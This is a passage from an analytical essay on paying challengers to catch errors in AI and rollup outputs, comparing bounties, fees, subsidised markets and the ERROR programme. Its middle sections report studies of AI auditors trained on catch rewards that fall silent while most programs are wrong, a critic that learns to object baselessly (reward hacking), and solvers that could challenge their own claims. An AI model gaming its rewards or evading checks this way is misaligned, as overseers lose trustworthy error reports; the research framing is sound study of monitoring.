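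The results for small companies suggest that detection depends on the rewards. Lawsuits brought only 29% of securities fraud to light at small companies, compared with 47% at large ones, and Dyck and colleagues think this is because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company. On the other two measures available for small companies, detection rates were slightly higher than at large ones, so being less prominent did not reduce detection on every measure.

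### The record on live rollups

Optimistic rollups already use paid challenges, so they are a natural source of evidence. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured over $30 billion in February 2025. Arbitrum posts a claim about once an hour, and challengers have roughly seven days to dispute it.

No public tally of successful challenges seems to exist as of late 2026, but the number on the large rollups appears to be very low.

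A well-designed rollup should produce few successful challenges. With the deposits and rewards in Mamageishvili and Felten's illustration, about one claim in 1.1 million is false. At one claim an hour, that means one false claim every 125 years. Ten or twenty years without a successful challenge would therefore be no cause for alarm, but it wouldn't test the rollup much either.

The count would also be low if challenges couldn't succeed, as has been true on some rollups. Blockworks' *Optimism's permissionless fault-proof system is now on OP Sepolia* reports that before Optimism introduced its dispute system, its protection against fraud was a seven-day window in which designated key holders could upgrade the system. Outsiders could not win a dispute on its main network until June 2024, when The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024) reported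 the launch.

Some dispute systems don't work. L2BEAT, a website that monitors rollups, describes a rollup whose dispute software can't resolve any dispute correctly because it predates a change to the chain's rules. L2BEAT also lists the proof system of another rollup, Kroma, as not fully functional. An empty record on chains like these isn't evidence of whether their claims are accurate.

Even where the system for disputing claims works, few people can use it. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) says that Base and Arbitrum let anyone check and dispute claims, but that the expertise, computing costs and locked-up money make the role unsuitable for most people. Arbitrum's protocol requires a stake of at least 3,600 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, though people can pool their money to meet it. In its documentation, Arbitrum expects very few participants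 to post claims on its main chain, since one honest participant is enough. For other chains that use its software, it strongly recommends allowing only approved parties to post and challenge claims, because open access invites spam and attacks. This may well make these smaller chains safer, but it also leaves fewer people who could raise a challenge if something went wrong.

*Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a forum post by a contributor to the Cartesi rollup project, adds that an attacker whose false claim stands could take a large part of the money on the rollup, while an honest challenger who wins gets none of it. An attacker can therefore afford to spend far more on a dispute. Someone deciding whether to watch for false claims has to consider both how likely they are to find one and whether they could afford to win the dispute that follows.

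Paid audits have found problems that the challenge record did not reveal. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* reports that an audit identified flaws in a backup dispute system in January 2026, and that the auditors confirmed the fixes in February. The flaws were in the software for settling disputes, so no challenger had missed a false claim. But years of unchallenged claims would not have revealed them, because claims that go unchallenged don't test that software.

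Lee and colleagues point out that a dishonest solver can challenge its own claim from a second account and win back the reward. A developer who counted this successful challenge as a catch would overestimate how many independent people were checking.

*Looking for Attention* (2025) argues that the arrangement depends on at least one honest participant diligently monitoring the rollup. Confirming that such a participant exists would require counting the people who independently recompute the results. Counting challenges isn't enough, because a rollup can go for years without a dispute whether it has ten diligent watchers or none.

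### The case that somebody will look

A category that nobody checks could attract challengers, because the first person to start checking it would keep every bounty. A customs broker who already specialises in musical instruments doesn't have to spend $100 learning the rules, and may know from experience which instruments are prone to errors.

The history of corporate fraud offers some support for this. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended on employees, the media and industry regulators, rather than on obvious watchdogs such as investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Access to information and the prospect of a monetary reward both made a significant difference to whether people came forward. An employee may learn about a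 fraud through ordinary work, with almost no extra effort. But the study covers only frauds that came to light, and the same researchers later estimated that about two-thirds of frauds go undetected.

*Optimistic Rollup is not secure enough than you think*, another forum post, treats intermediaries who offer fast withdrawals as the only plausible candidates for checking rollups without a reward. They pay users immediately for funds that the rollup will not release until the challenge window closes, so they bear the loss if the money turns out not to be there. They can't count on other people's checks to protect them. Even so, the post argues, an intermediary's decision to check also depends on how likely it thinks an attack is, so only a very cautious one would check every time.

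A specialist looking for neglected categories also can't tell why a category has no proven errors unless the developer publishes the number of checks as well as the number of errors. Perhaps nobody has examined it, or perhaps several people have and found no errors.

Cheap AI checkers are a stronger reason to doubt that these beliefs can last. Shi and Joo predict that, as language models improve, the cost of proving an error will fall toward zero and the chance of detecting one will approach certainty. In the customs example, the lower cost alone could be enough to make checking worthwhile. If an AI model can check an output for two cents, checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.02%, well below the 0.1% that challengers expect. They would expect to make eight cents per check without changing their beliefs. A reliable checker could go through all 50,000 outputs for $1,000 and find about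 2,500 errors, which would correct the mistaken belief within the first month. It might also not need to learn each category separately, which would remove most of the cost of exploring.

False alarms could make this unprofitable. Suppose the challenger pays a person $2 to confirm each suspected error before submitting it. In 1,000 outputs, the challenger expects to find one real error, worth $100. An AI model that wrongly flags 1% of the correct answers raises about ten false alarms, for a total cost of $42 and an expected profit of $58. A model that wrongly flags 5% raises about fifty, for a total cost of $122 and an expected loss of $22. The false-alarm rate therefore matters as much as the price, and it is likely to be highest on unfamiliar tasks. A checker built on a model similar to the solver may also miss errors that both make.

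Better models will close the gap faster for some tasks than for others. If the evidence for an error is in the output itself or in public documents, a cheap checker can explore thousands of obscure categories, and a belief as wrong as the one in the customs example probably won't last long. Such a belief could last much longer if a check requires something a model can't supply for two cents, such as a laboratory test of a shipment's contents.

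## What happens when AI auditors are trained on rewards for catches

An AI challenger trained with rewards for catching errors and penalties for false alarms learns to object only where objecting has been rewarded, without needing to estimate the error rate. Agarwal and colleagues used the solver and auditor described earlier to study whether such a model keeps objecting.

### The auditor's side of the game

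The deterrence condition describes the solver's incentive, and the auditor has a similar one. In the model, auditing an answer means sending it to the judge at a cost C. The auditor earns B if the answer is wrong and pays F for a false alarm if it is right. When a share a of the solver's answers is right, an audit is worth on average

(1 − a)B − aF − C = B − C − a(B + F)

Agarwal and colleagues call this the audit margin. It shrinks as the solver improves and reaches zero when

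a = (B − C) / (B + F)

The solver is indifferent at a check rate of G/(R − P), as before, and these two rates together form the game's only equilibrium.

With the customs figures and no charge for false alarms, a is 98%, which gives the 2% error rate. Charging challengers $10 for each false alarm would raise the equilibrium error rate to about 11%, because in this model every audit of a right answer counts as a false alarm. A developer has good reason to impose such a charge, since the judge's time is expensive, but the charge makes auditing profitable only where errors are fairly common.

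Training may never settle at the equilibrium. The verifier's dilemma can cause a cycle in which the auditor stops auditing once the solver is careful, the solver becomes careless, and the auditor starts again. At the equilibrium rates, each side earns the same whatever it does, so neither has a reason to return if it drifts slightly. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier mathematical results showing that common learning methods can circle such an equilibrium without ever reaching it.

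In the basic model, training can't settle on a better outcome because audits are costly. If audits and false alarms were free, a careful solver could coexist with an auditor that checked everything, because the auditor would gain nothing by stopping. An extended version of the model, in which the solver makes honest mistakes and the judge sometimes errs, allows the same outcome even with costly audits. The reward for a catch has to be large enough that the negative verdicts no amount of care would prevent cover the auditor's costs. But the developer then pays for an audit of every answer, and some of the "catches" are the judge's mistakes.

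Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found a related gap between theory and training in another game, between a prover and an estimator. The game's incentives are sound at equilibrium, but the trained agents learned strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or were uninformative.

Agarwal and colleagues propose continually changing the rewards. The developer wants a careful solver and hardly any audits, but that outcome is not an equilibrium. Because trained models change their behaviour gradually, a controller that adjusts the rewards often enough might still hold the solver and auditor near it.

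### The experiment

Both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for programming. The 3,609 training tasks came from three public collections of programming problems. In each of 80 rounds, the researchers trained the solver for 75 steps with the auditor fixed, then the auditor for 75 steps with the solver fixed.

The default rewards were as follows. A test "fails" when the program gives a result that the test doesn't expect.

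| Outcome | Solver | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Program right, auditor silent | +1 | +0.05 |
| Program right, test passes | +1 | 0 |
| Program right, test fails (false alarm) | +1 | −1 |
| Program wrong, auditor silent | +0.1 | 0 |
| Program wrong, test passes (miss) | +0.1 | −0.15 |
| Program wrong, test fails (catch) | −1 | +1 |
| Solver declines the task | +0.1 | none |

An unusable test cost the auditor 2.

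One run kept these rewards throughout. In the main run, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards before each round. These were the default set and seven variants with, for example, larger rewards for catches or for declining a task. The controller more often chose sets that had recently scored well, but kept trying the others. The score counted 1 for a correct program without a false alarm, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for a declined task, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed error.

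Of the two other baselines, one trained both models on rewards of 0 or 1, and the other trained only the solver. Each variant had a single training run, so it's unknown how much the results would vary between runs.

### An auditor that stopped objecting

Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor submitted no test 99.7% of the time when checked at round 46. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had become more competent, and once correct programs were common, the rewards gave the auditor too little reason to keep inspecting. On this reading, the run is a direct example of the verifier's dilemma.

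Their other figures suggest that a shortage of errors is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because this auditor went silent while more than half of the programs for held-out tasks were wrong. At round 46, the average score on those tasks was −0.166. With a silent auditor, the score is roughly the share of right programs minus the share of wrong ones, so about 58% must have been wrong, or somewhat fewer if the solver declined some tasks. At the end of training, 59.8% were wrong, barely below the 61.9% at the start. The solver may have improved more on the training tasks, where the auditor earned its rewards.

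Bad tests could explain it. Suppose the auditor's tests expose 30% of wrong programs but also fail 30% of correct ones. Under the default rewards, submitting a test then earns more on average than staying silent only if more than 64% of programs are wrong. Unusable tests would lower the auditor's reward further, by an average of 0.1 per test if just one in twenty were unusable.

Once the auditor is silent, it may also find it hard to start again. The training method compares eight attempts at the same program and reinforces the better ones. If each attempt is silent 99.7% of the time, all eight are silent in about 98% of cases, which leaves nothing to compare. The auditor therefore gets almost no evidence about whether a test would have earned a reward. Human challengers who never check an obscure category are stuck in much the same way, except that they can hold a wrong belief about the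 error rate, while the auditor has no belief about it.

The auditor's situation is only partly comparable to a human challenger's, because the auditor always had the program in front of it and looking carried no penalty. Silence meant submitting no test, so the experiment measures reluctance to object. A challenger in the customs example has to decide whether to spend $2 before seeing any sign of an error.

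### Changing the rewards during training

With adaptive rewards, the share of held-out samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 0.619 to 0.286. Agarwal and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate. It ended at 0.598 with the fixed default rewards, 0.608 with the 0-or-1 rewards and 0.622 for the solver trained alone.

Most of the improvement came from declining tasks. When the researchers forced the final solver to attempt every task, it got 58% wrong, not much better than at the start. But it failed 86% of the tasks it would otherwise have declined. So the solver had learned to recognise many of the tasks it was likely to fail, which is useful even if its programming hardly improved.

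It is less clear that the auditor had much to do with this. The solver's rewards also depended on the reference tests, so training could penalise an error that the auditor had missed. For example, one set of rewards gave 0.55 for declining. Even if the auditor flagged nothing, the solver would do better to decline any task on which it had less than a 50% chance of success. Four of the eight sets gave the solver a similar reason to decline hard tasks, and the controller used them in 39 of the 80 rounds. Under the default rewards, the solver has no reason to decline anything if the auditor flags nothing, because an uncaught error gets the same 0.1 reward as declining.

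Agarwal and colleagues also paired saved versions of the solver with saved versions of the auditor from different points in the run. These are some of the average scores:

| | Untrained auditor | Auditor from round 22 | Final auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained solver | −0.053 | 0.078 | 0.085 |
| Final solver | 0.176 | 0.286 | 0.213 |

Training the solver helped more than training the auditor, as Agarwal and colleagues also say. The auditor's average contribution across all the solvers peaked at round 22 and then fluctuated. This is better than the collapse under fixed rewards, but there is little sign that the auditor kept getting better at finding errors as the solver improved.

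It is also unclear whether the controller's choices mattered. It used each set of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Choosing among the eight sets at random might have worked about as well. The main baselines don't test this, because each kept one set of rewards throughout. Changing the rewards less often seemed to help. The final result was best with 40 longer rounds, worse with 80, and worst with 160 shorter ones, but this comparison also rests on single runs.

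In the baseline with 0-or-1 rewards, the auditor earned 1 for catching an error, 1 for a test that a correct program passed, and nothing for staying silent. This is close to a subsidy, because the auditor could earn its reward without finding an error, and it did stay active. The solver's error rate hardly changed. But a wrong program earned the solver 0 in that run whether or not the auditor caught it, so auditing could not lower the solver's reward for errors, and the result is little evidence of whether subsidised checks deter them.

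The researchers then tried the models on 400 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark not used in training. The solver trained with adaptive rewards submitted a wrong program on 56.75% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the 0-or-1 baseline. But it declined so many tasks that its overall score was lower than those of the baseline, the solver trained alone and even the original model.

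The scoring is partly responsible for this. A wrong program scores 0.5 if the auditor catches it, while a declined task scores only 0.1, so a solver paired with a good auditor can score higher by submitting wrong programs than by declining. When the researchers forced answers to the LiveCodeBench tasks that the solver had declined, 99% were wrong, so declining lost very few right answers. The solver still solved fewer tasks overall than the 0-or-1 baseline. Agarwal and colleagues regard the lower score as a calibration problem, since the balance between attempting and declining that suited the training tasks didn't suit harder ones.

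### Adaptive rewards instead of a subsidy

If auditors stop objecting because the rewards don't make it worthwhile, a developer could make objecting more rewarding whenever that happens, without funding checks directly. One of the eight sets of rewards is meant to do this. It raises the reward for a catch to 1.7, cuts the penalty for a false alarm to 0.55, and penalizes the auditor 0.2 for staying silent about a wrong program and 0.65 for a test that misses an error. It also stops rewarding silence about right programs.

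How much this helps depends on how good the auditor is. The table shows the share of programs that must be wrong before submitting a test earns more reward on average than staying silent, ignoring unusable tests. The accuracy figures are again hypothetical.

| Auditor's tests | Default rewards | Rewards that favour catches |
|---|---|---|
| Expose 30% of wrong programs, fail 30% of right ones | 64% | 39% |
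| Expose 80% of wrong programs, fail 1% of right ones | 7% | 0.4% |

With the rewards that favour catches, a good auditor would keep submitting tests at the customs example's true error rate of 5%, and even at its equilibrium rate of 2%. A poor auditor would submit none at either rate, and an auditor is most likely to be poor at kinds of task it has rarely seen.

The larger difficulty is that somebody has to know about the errors the auditor missed. Otherwise, the developer can't penalise silence about a wrong program, and the controller can't score a round. In programming, reference tests reveal these errors cheaply. For customs codes, the developer would have to pay the judge to examine outputs that nobody had challenged, which is a form of subsidised checking. For tasks without reference tests, Agarwal and colleagues themselves propose sending a random share of the unflagged answers to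 the judge.

Adaptive rewards also depend on averages, because the controller uses the average score to set the same rewards for all kinds of task. If one of the 500 customs categories went from entirely right to entirely wrong and the auditor missed it, the average score would fall by 0.004, much less than the 0.017 gap between the controller's highest and lowest final estimates. If the controller scored each round on 200 randomly drawn outputs, the number of held-out tasks in the experiment, there would be a 67% chance that none came from the faulty category.

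An auditor that learns to stay silent on common tasks might also do so on rare ones, since the same weights handle both. If it trains mostly on kinds of task that the solver does well, silence could become its default everywhere. This seems plausible, but the experiment offers no evidence either way, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't compare common and rare kinds of task, and 178 of their 200 held-out tasks came from the same collection. Both models were also small by 2026 standards, and programming is unusually easy to check because running a test settles most disputes.

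For obscure tasks, the experiment mainly warns that an AI auditor can stop raising objections while errors are still common, so a developer who sees few objections shouldn't conclude that there are few errors.

### Critics that gain nothing from silence

Other researchers have trained challengers, which they usually call critics, alongside solvers and have not seen them stop reporting errors. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic named one likely error in each of the solver's outputs, and an automatic checker confirmed or rejected it. If the error was real, the critic received a reward of 1 and the solver 0. If it wasn't, the rewards were reversed. The instructions always asked the critic for an error, and it would have received nothing for staying silent, so the important question is whether it kept finding real ones.

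On the whole, training helped the critic keep finding errors as the solver improved. An earlier version of the paper, *RLAC* (2025), compares the trained critic with one that was frozen while the solver learned. Over three rounds of training on programming tasks, the share of tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the frozen critic but stayed above 39% for the trained one. In a second experiment, the solver wrote short biographies. By the sixteenth round, about 40% of the facts that the trained critic singled out were wrong, while the figure for the frozen critic had dropped to about 19%. Over the same period, the share of false facts in the solver's biographies fell from 38% to 18%. Errors were still common, so these results don't show how the critic would perform if only one fact in a thousand were false.

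The frozen critic's decline suggests that a challenger has to keep learning to stay useful. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a critic that advised an AI agent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The agent with a frozen critic did well early in training, but its progress slowed and the agent with a critic trained alongside it overtook it, probably because the agent's later mistakes were subtler.

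A critic can also keep objecting for bad reasons. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to argue before a weaker AI judge that a solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the critic's reward was the share of votes that went against the solver, so there was no penalty for a baseless objection. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

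Some of the late objections identified steps that the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, which tended to persuade the judge. With a word limit, the training made the solver more accurate than training without a critic, so a critic that objects too often can still be useful. But the number of objections was a poor measure of the number of errors, both for Kenton and colleagues' critic, which objected to nearly everything, and for the silent auditor, which objected to almost nothing.

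When there is almost nothing left to find, a critic that has to give a verdict may start guessing. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic had to tell a model's answers from an expert's. As the model approached the expert's level, the critic's verdicts came closer to random guesses, and the noise made training unstable. Showing the critic both answers side by side and letting it declare a tie fixed the problem.

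The researchers ran these critics on the training outputs regardless of how likely an error was, and paid for the computing themselves, so none of the critics had to decide whether an output was worth checking. Paying human challengers $2 a check to do the same would cost the customs developer $100,000 a month.

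## Fees, larger bounties and market subsidies compared

Customs challengers expect to lose $1.90 on every check, so a developer who wants the work done has to cover that loss. The simplest way is to raise the bounty. The developer could also pay a fee for each check or subsidise a betting market on whether outputs are wrong. These offers can look equally good to a challenger but cost the developer very different amounts.

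### A larger bounty or a fee

If challengers believe that 0.1% of outputs are wrong, a check that costs them $2 is worthwhile only if the bounty is at least $2,000. But 5% of outputs are actually wrong, so the developer pays the $2,000 bounty on one check in twenty, an average of $100 per check for work the challenger would have done for $2.

Suppose the developer leaves the bounty at $100 and adds a fee. The challenger thinks the bounty is worth ten cents per check, so a fee of $1.90 covers the rest. The developer pays the $1.90 plus an average of $5 in bounties, or $6.90 per check.

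More generally, let C be the cost of a check, q the believed error rate and p the true one. A bounty that covers the cost by itself has to be C/q, and the developer pays it on a share p of checks. The average cost per check is

C × p/q

So a bounty overpays by the ratio of the true error rate to the believed one, which is fifty in the customs example. If the developer offers a smaller bounty B and a fee of C − qB to cover the rest, the average cost is

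(C − qB) + pB = C + (p − q)B

Each extra dollar of bounty costs the developer p on average but reduces the fee by only q. In the customs example, each extra dollar adds 4.9 cents to the average cost of a check.

The table shows what the developer would pay per check at three different true error rates, if challengers believe the rate is 0.1%.

| Offer | True rate 5% | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.01% |
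|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 bounty | $100 | $2 | $0.20 |
| $1.90 fee and $100 bounty | $6.90 | $2 | $1.91 |
| $2 fee, no bounty | $2 | $2 | $2 |

When challengers estimate the error rate correctly, every offer costs the same. When they overestimate it, the large bounty costs the least, because challengers are paid an average of 20 cents for $2 of work. They would presumably notice after a while that they were losing money and stop checking.

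A fee without a bounty is the cheapest option in the first column, but it gives the challenger no reason to look carefully. Adding the bounty costs the developer $4.90 more and rewards the challenger for finding an error.

A fee also works better when the developer doesn't know what challengers believe. If challengers think the error rate is 0.01%, a $2,000 bounty is worth only 20 cents per check to them and attracts nobody. The fee and the old bounty together are worth $1.91 per check, so raising the fee by nine cents would be enough to attract them.

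The large bounty would get cheaper if checking made the solver more careful. Its cost per check would fall to $2 by the time the error rate reached 0.1%, the challengers' break-even point. But the fee leads to the same error rate. A challenger who receives $1.90 for a real check needs only ten more cents from bounties, and a $100 bounty covers that on average if one output in a thousand is wrong. The large bounty therefore deters errors no better than the fee here, and it costs far more while errors are still common.

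Suppose the developer wants 500 checks in one category, enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from the 2% at which challengers break even on the ordinary $100 bounty. The checks cost about $3,450 with the fee and the $100 bounty, or about $50,000 with the $2,000 bounty. If the developer then publishes the result, the $100 bounty should attract challengers to that category without a fee, at least until the error rate falls to 2%.

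### The risk of finding nothing

These calculations assume that challengers care only about their average profit. A challenger who makes 1,000 checks for the $2,000 bounty spends $2,000 and, by their own estimate, has a 37% chance of finding no errors. With the fee, the most they can lose on the same 1,000 checks is $100. A challenger who dislikes risk would want a bounty of more than $2,000, which makes the comparison worse for bounties.

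Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* describes a payment that is just as risky but doesn't depend on the challenger's beliefs. Ought, a research organisation, wanted a way to pay for small contributions, such as edits to a web page, when assessing an edit might cost more than the edit is worth. The payer assesses each contribution with probability ε. If the payer assesses a contribution and values it at r, the contributor receives r/ε. Otherwise, the contributor receives nothing. On average, contributors receive the value of their work, and the payer can make the average cost of assessment as low as they like by reducing ε.

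A customs developer could use this to pay for checks by assessing one check in a thousand and paying $2,000 if it was done properly. To a challenger who believes the error rate is 0.1%, this is the same gamble as the $2,000 bounty, with the same prize and odds. But it costs the developer $2 per check instead of $100. This is because the developer sets the odds and can state them, while a challenger seeking a bounty has to guess the error rate that determines the odds of winning.

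Rare, large payments are still a poor way to pay people. Ought points out that the payments would vary enormously and that real participants are not indifferent to risk. Assessing one check in ten and paying $20 would be much easier for them to accept, but the developer would have to assess a hundred times as many checks.

### Subsidising a market

A developer could also let people bet on whether each output is wrong. In an ordinary betting market, a challenger who found an error could profit only if someone else bet that the output was right, and few people trade on obscure customs codes. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, from the early 2000s, solves this by having a sponsor accept every bet. The sponsor expects to lose money in exchange for the information.

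The usual version builds on the log score, a way of grading forecasts. A forecaster states a probability x that the output is wrong. The score is log x if it is wrong and log(1 − x) if it is right, using natural logarithms. Scores are never above zero, and they are closer to zero when the forecaster gave a higher probability to what happened. Someone who really believes the probability is q expects a score of

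q log x + (1 − q) log(1 − x)

This is highest when x = q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

To turn the score into a market, the developer posts an opening probability, and anyone can replace the current figure with their own. After the judge rules, each participant receives the difference between their own score and the score of the figure they replaced, multiplied by b, an amount of money that sets the size of the stakes. If the difference is negative, they pay. When the payments are added up, the intermediate scores cancel out, so the developer's bill depends only on the opening and closing probabilities, no matter how many people took part. With fees, paying ten people to check the same output would cost ten fees.

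Suppose the opening probability matches the challengers' belief q. After a perfect check, a challenger can move the figure to 100% or to zero. They earn b log(1/q) if the output is wrong and b log(1/(1 − q)) if it is right, so before checking they expect

b × [q log(1/q) + (1 − q) log(1/(1 − q))]

The quantity in square brackets is the entropy of q, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is greatest when q is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. When q is 0.1%, it is about 0.0079, so b must be about $253 for a check to earn $2.

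| Believed error rate | Bounty needed | b needed | Market payment for an error | Market payment for confirming a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | $10 | $30 | $0.52 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $253 | $1,747 | $0.25 |
| 0.01% | $20,000 | $1,959 | $18,041 | $0.20 |

As errors become rarer, the incentive to check shrinks more slowly under the market than under a fixed bounty, because the market pays more for a more surprising error. When the believed error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, the expected value of a fixed bounty falls fifty-fold, while the entropy falls about twenty-five-fold. But the entropy still approaches zero as the believed error rate does, so no fixed value of b can keep people checking a solver they think is nearly perfect.

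The market has the same problem as a bounty when beliefs are wrong, because nearly all of its money goes to people who find errors. With b at $253 and a true error rate of 5%, a check costs the developer about $88, slightly less than the $100 for the large bounty and nearly thirteen times as much as the fee and the old bounty.

Opening the market at a less confident figure doesn't increase the reward for checking. If the developer opened it at 50% with the same b, a challenger could expect to make $173 per output by moving the figure to 0.1% without checking the output. Checking it would add another $2, as before, because the extra reward depends on the challenger's own uncertainty, which the developer can't change by posting a different number.

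The market is better than a fee at discouraging people from pretending to check. Someone who lowers the market's estimated chance of an error from 0.1% to 0.01% without looking gains 23 cents if the output is right and loses $582 if it is wrong. Even if the error rate is really 0.1%, they lose about 35 cents on average. But this works only if the judge eventually rules on outputs that nobody has disputed. If the developer treats those outputs as right, anyone can collect the 25 cents by declaring them sound. The judge could instead rule on a random share of them, with larger payments to compensate, but those rulings would add to the cost.

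### Paying for persuasion

To save on rulings, a developer might reward challengers for how far their evidence moves an evaluator's opinion, without ever settling who was right. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show how this can discourage people from providing context. In their example, a buyer thinks an event is 10% likely. A seller knows one fact that would raise this to 40% and another that would then bring it down to 20%. If the event happens, revealing only the first fact improves the buyer's log score by 1.39, and revealing both improves it by 0.69. The seller therefore does better to leave out the correction. (These figures cover only the case in which the event happens. Averaging over both outcomes, as the paper's own definition of value does, gives 0.31 and 0.04, so the temptation is even stronger.)

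The remedy Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose is to let the buyer look at further information about an offer before paying for it, then at information about that information, and so on to a fixed depth. They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what the sellers will offer would prefer this procedure to any other in a broad class. They also adapt the idea to training AI models, but acknowledge that this version is imperfect. Both uses need somebody to supply this information, and there may be nobody to do so for a customs code that only one challenger has ever looked at.

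### Staking the judge's time

In his 2014 essay *Of arguments and wagers*, Paul Christiano (2020) considers how to use bets to save the time of a judge, whom he calls Judy. Two people who disagree each bet that Judy would side with them if she heard the arguments. If either refuses the bet, she can treat the matter as settled without hearing it.

If both sides accept a bet with Judy, she may be able to charge them for the hearing. Suppose each side is confident enough to risk $1,000 to win $500, and a hearing takes $500 worth of Judy's time. If she makes that bet with both of them, the loser pays her $1,000 after the hearing, she pays the winner $500, and she keeps the remaining $500 whichever way she rules. Both sides also have a reason to investigate further before going to her, because any money they jointly lose by disagreeing goes to Judy.

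For obscure tasks, the weak point is the rule that a claim counts as settled if nobody bets against it. A challenger who thinks that one customs code in a thousand is wrong won't bet against an unchecked code at close to even odds. The claim is then settled without a hearing, just as an unchallenged result becomes final when its challenge window closes. Betting reveals existing disagreements but gives people little reason to look for new ones.

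A reader objected that the odds would depend on which side could take more risk. Christiano replied that the scheme works if someone on the right side will risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If the people who expect her to agree with them won't together risk that much, he thought the scheme mostly wouldn't work unless Judy was "willing to risk her own attention". She could do this by giving the participants a budget of minutes to bet with.

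The essay calls these minutes attention points. One point might be worth a minute of Judy's time, and anyone who runs out of points can't make more claims or use more of her time. To keep luck from deciding the outcome, Christiano suggests staking at most 1/√N of the total pool on each of N similar claims. With ten minutes staked on each of the month's 50,000 customs codes, the pool would have to be at least about 37 hours. Judging every code for ten minutes would take more than 8,300 hours.

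An attention budget is a subsidy, but it covers a different cost from the fee. It removes the challenger's risk of losing money in a dispute, but the challenger still pays the $2 for the check itself. Christiano had very intelligent machines in mind as the arguers, and wanted to use the overseer's time efficiently while being "more cavalier" with the machines' time. That makes sense if running another check costs almost nothing, but a human challenger, such as a customs broker, would still want to be paid for checking.

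The budget could also encourage challengers to check obscure tasks. If unspent minutes expire and the developer reserves some for a subject such as antique musical instruments, a challenger who wants to win disputes may as well look there, even if errors seem unlikely. Without the reservation, they would probably spend those minutes on tasks where they already expect errors.

### A fee and a bonus for checking science

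The ERROR programme (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) pays reviewers a fee to check published papers and a bonus for finding mistakes. The psychologists Malte Elson and Ruben Arslan launched it in February 2024. Authors who submit a paper receive 250 Swiss francs, according to Horizons' *Mistakes for sale* (2024). Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* (2024) reports that reviewers receive at least $285 if they find nothing and more than $1,000 if they find significant errors. If a review leads to a recommendation to retract the paper, the reviewer gets an extra $2,835.

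The guaranteed payment of $285 is modest for this kind of work. One of the reviewed authors said in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that $1,000 might be enough to interest a postdoctoral researcher earning $58,000 a year. At that salary, $1,000 is roughly a week's pay and $285 is a little over a day's.

Arslan had previously tried a bounty without a fee, offering up to €760 in October 2018 to anyone who reported errors in papers he published as first author from then on (Arslan, 2018). *The case for a bug bounty in ML*, a more recent essay, proposes the same approach on a larger scale, with bounties of $5,000 to $50,000 for errors in a hundred machine-learning papers, depending on how serious the error is. Its author reports finding something wrong in about a third of the papers they read closely enough to build on.

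A bounty makes more sense when challengers expect errors to be common. If they believe that a third of papers contain an error that would earn a bounty, the true rate can be at most three times as high, so the bounty can overpay by at most a factor of three. If they believe the rate is 0.1%, it could overpay by a factor of a thousand.

ERROR has produced few results so far. The Transmitter reported in mid-2024 that one review was complete and twelve were under way. By July 2025, the programme had published four, according to a letter from Elson in Gelman (2025), *The ERROR project*. One of the four papers reviewed had a major error that affected a core conclusion. The programme plans to publish about a hundred reviews over four years, and the University of Bern's *ERROR* page gives January 2028 as the end date. By July 2025, then, it had published about 4% of its planned reviews in the first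 third of its time.

One major error in four papers is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 80%. The sample also isn't random, because ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree, and by August 2024 two selected papers had gone unreviewed because their authors declined. Researchers who doubt their own work may be less likely to agree. One of the programme's goals is to estimate whether paying for error detection is worth the cost. *ERЯOR*, a later talk abstract by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, still lists this as a goal and gives no estimate.

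ERROR doesn't test whether a fee can get people to check obscure work, because it selects influential papers. Its organisers also expect most published research to contain at least some errors. It does show that reviewers will accept a small guaranteed payment with a larger bonus, although money may not have been the main attraction. Russell Poldrack, who did the first completed review, said the job sounded fun.

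A reader of Gelman's blog worried that authors might plant mistakes and split the bonus with a friend. Elson replied that hiding an error for years, in the hope that the paper would become influential enough for ERROR to select, was a bad way to earn a few thousand francs. ERROR also doesn't let authors nominate their own papers or reviewers. Raising the bounty on customs codes to $2,000 would come with no such protection, because an insider who could make the solver produce a wrong code could tell a friend about it the same day. A larger bounty would also give them more to share.

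### Collecting a fee without checking

So far, the comparison strongly favours the fee, but the $6.90 figure is right only if every check the developer pays for is real. As in the verifier's dilemma, a challenger can report "no error found" without looking. A challenger who does this makes a profit of $1.90, while one who does the check expects only to break even.

The temptation to skip the check is always as large as the fee. The fee has to be C − qB, the part of the cost that the challenger doesn't expect to recover in bounties, and skipping the check saves that same amount. A challenger who knew that the true error rate was 5% would rather do the check, because checking would earn it $3 on top of the fee, but that challenger would have checked for the old bounty without a fee.

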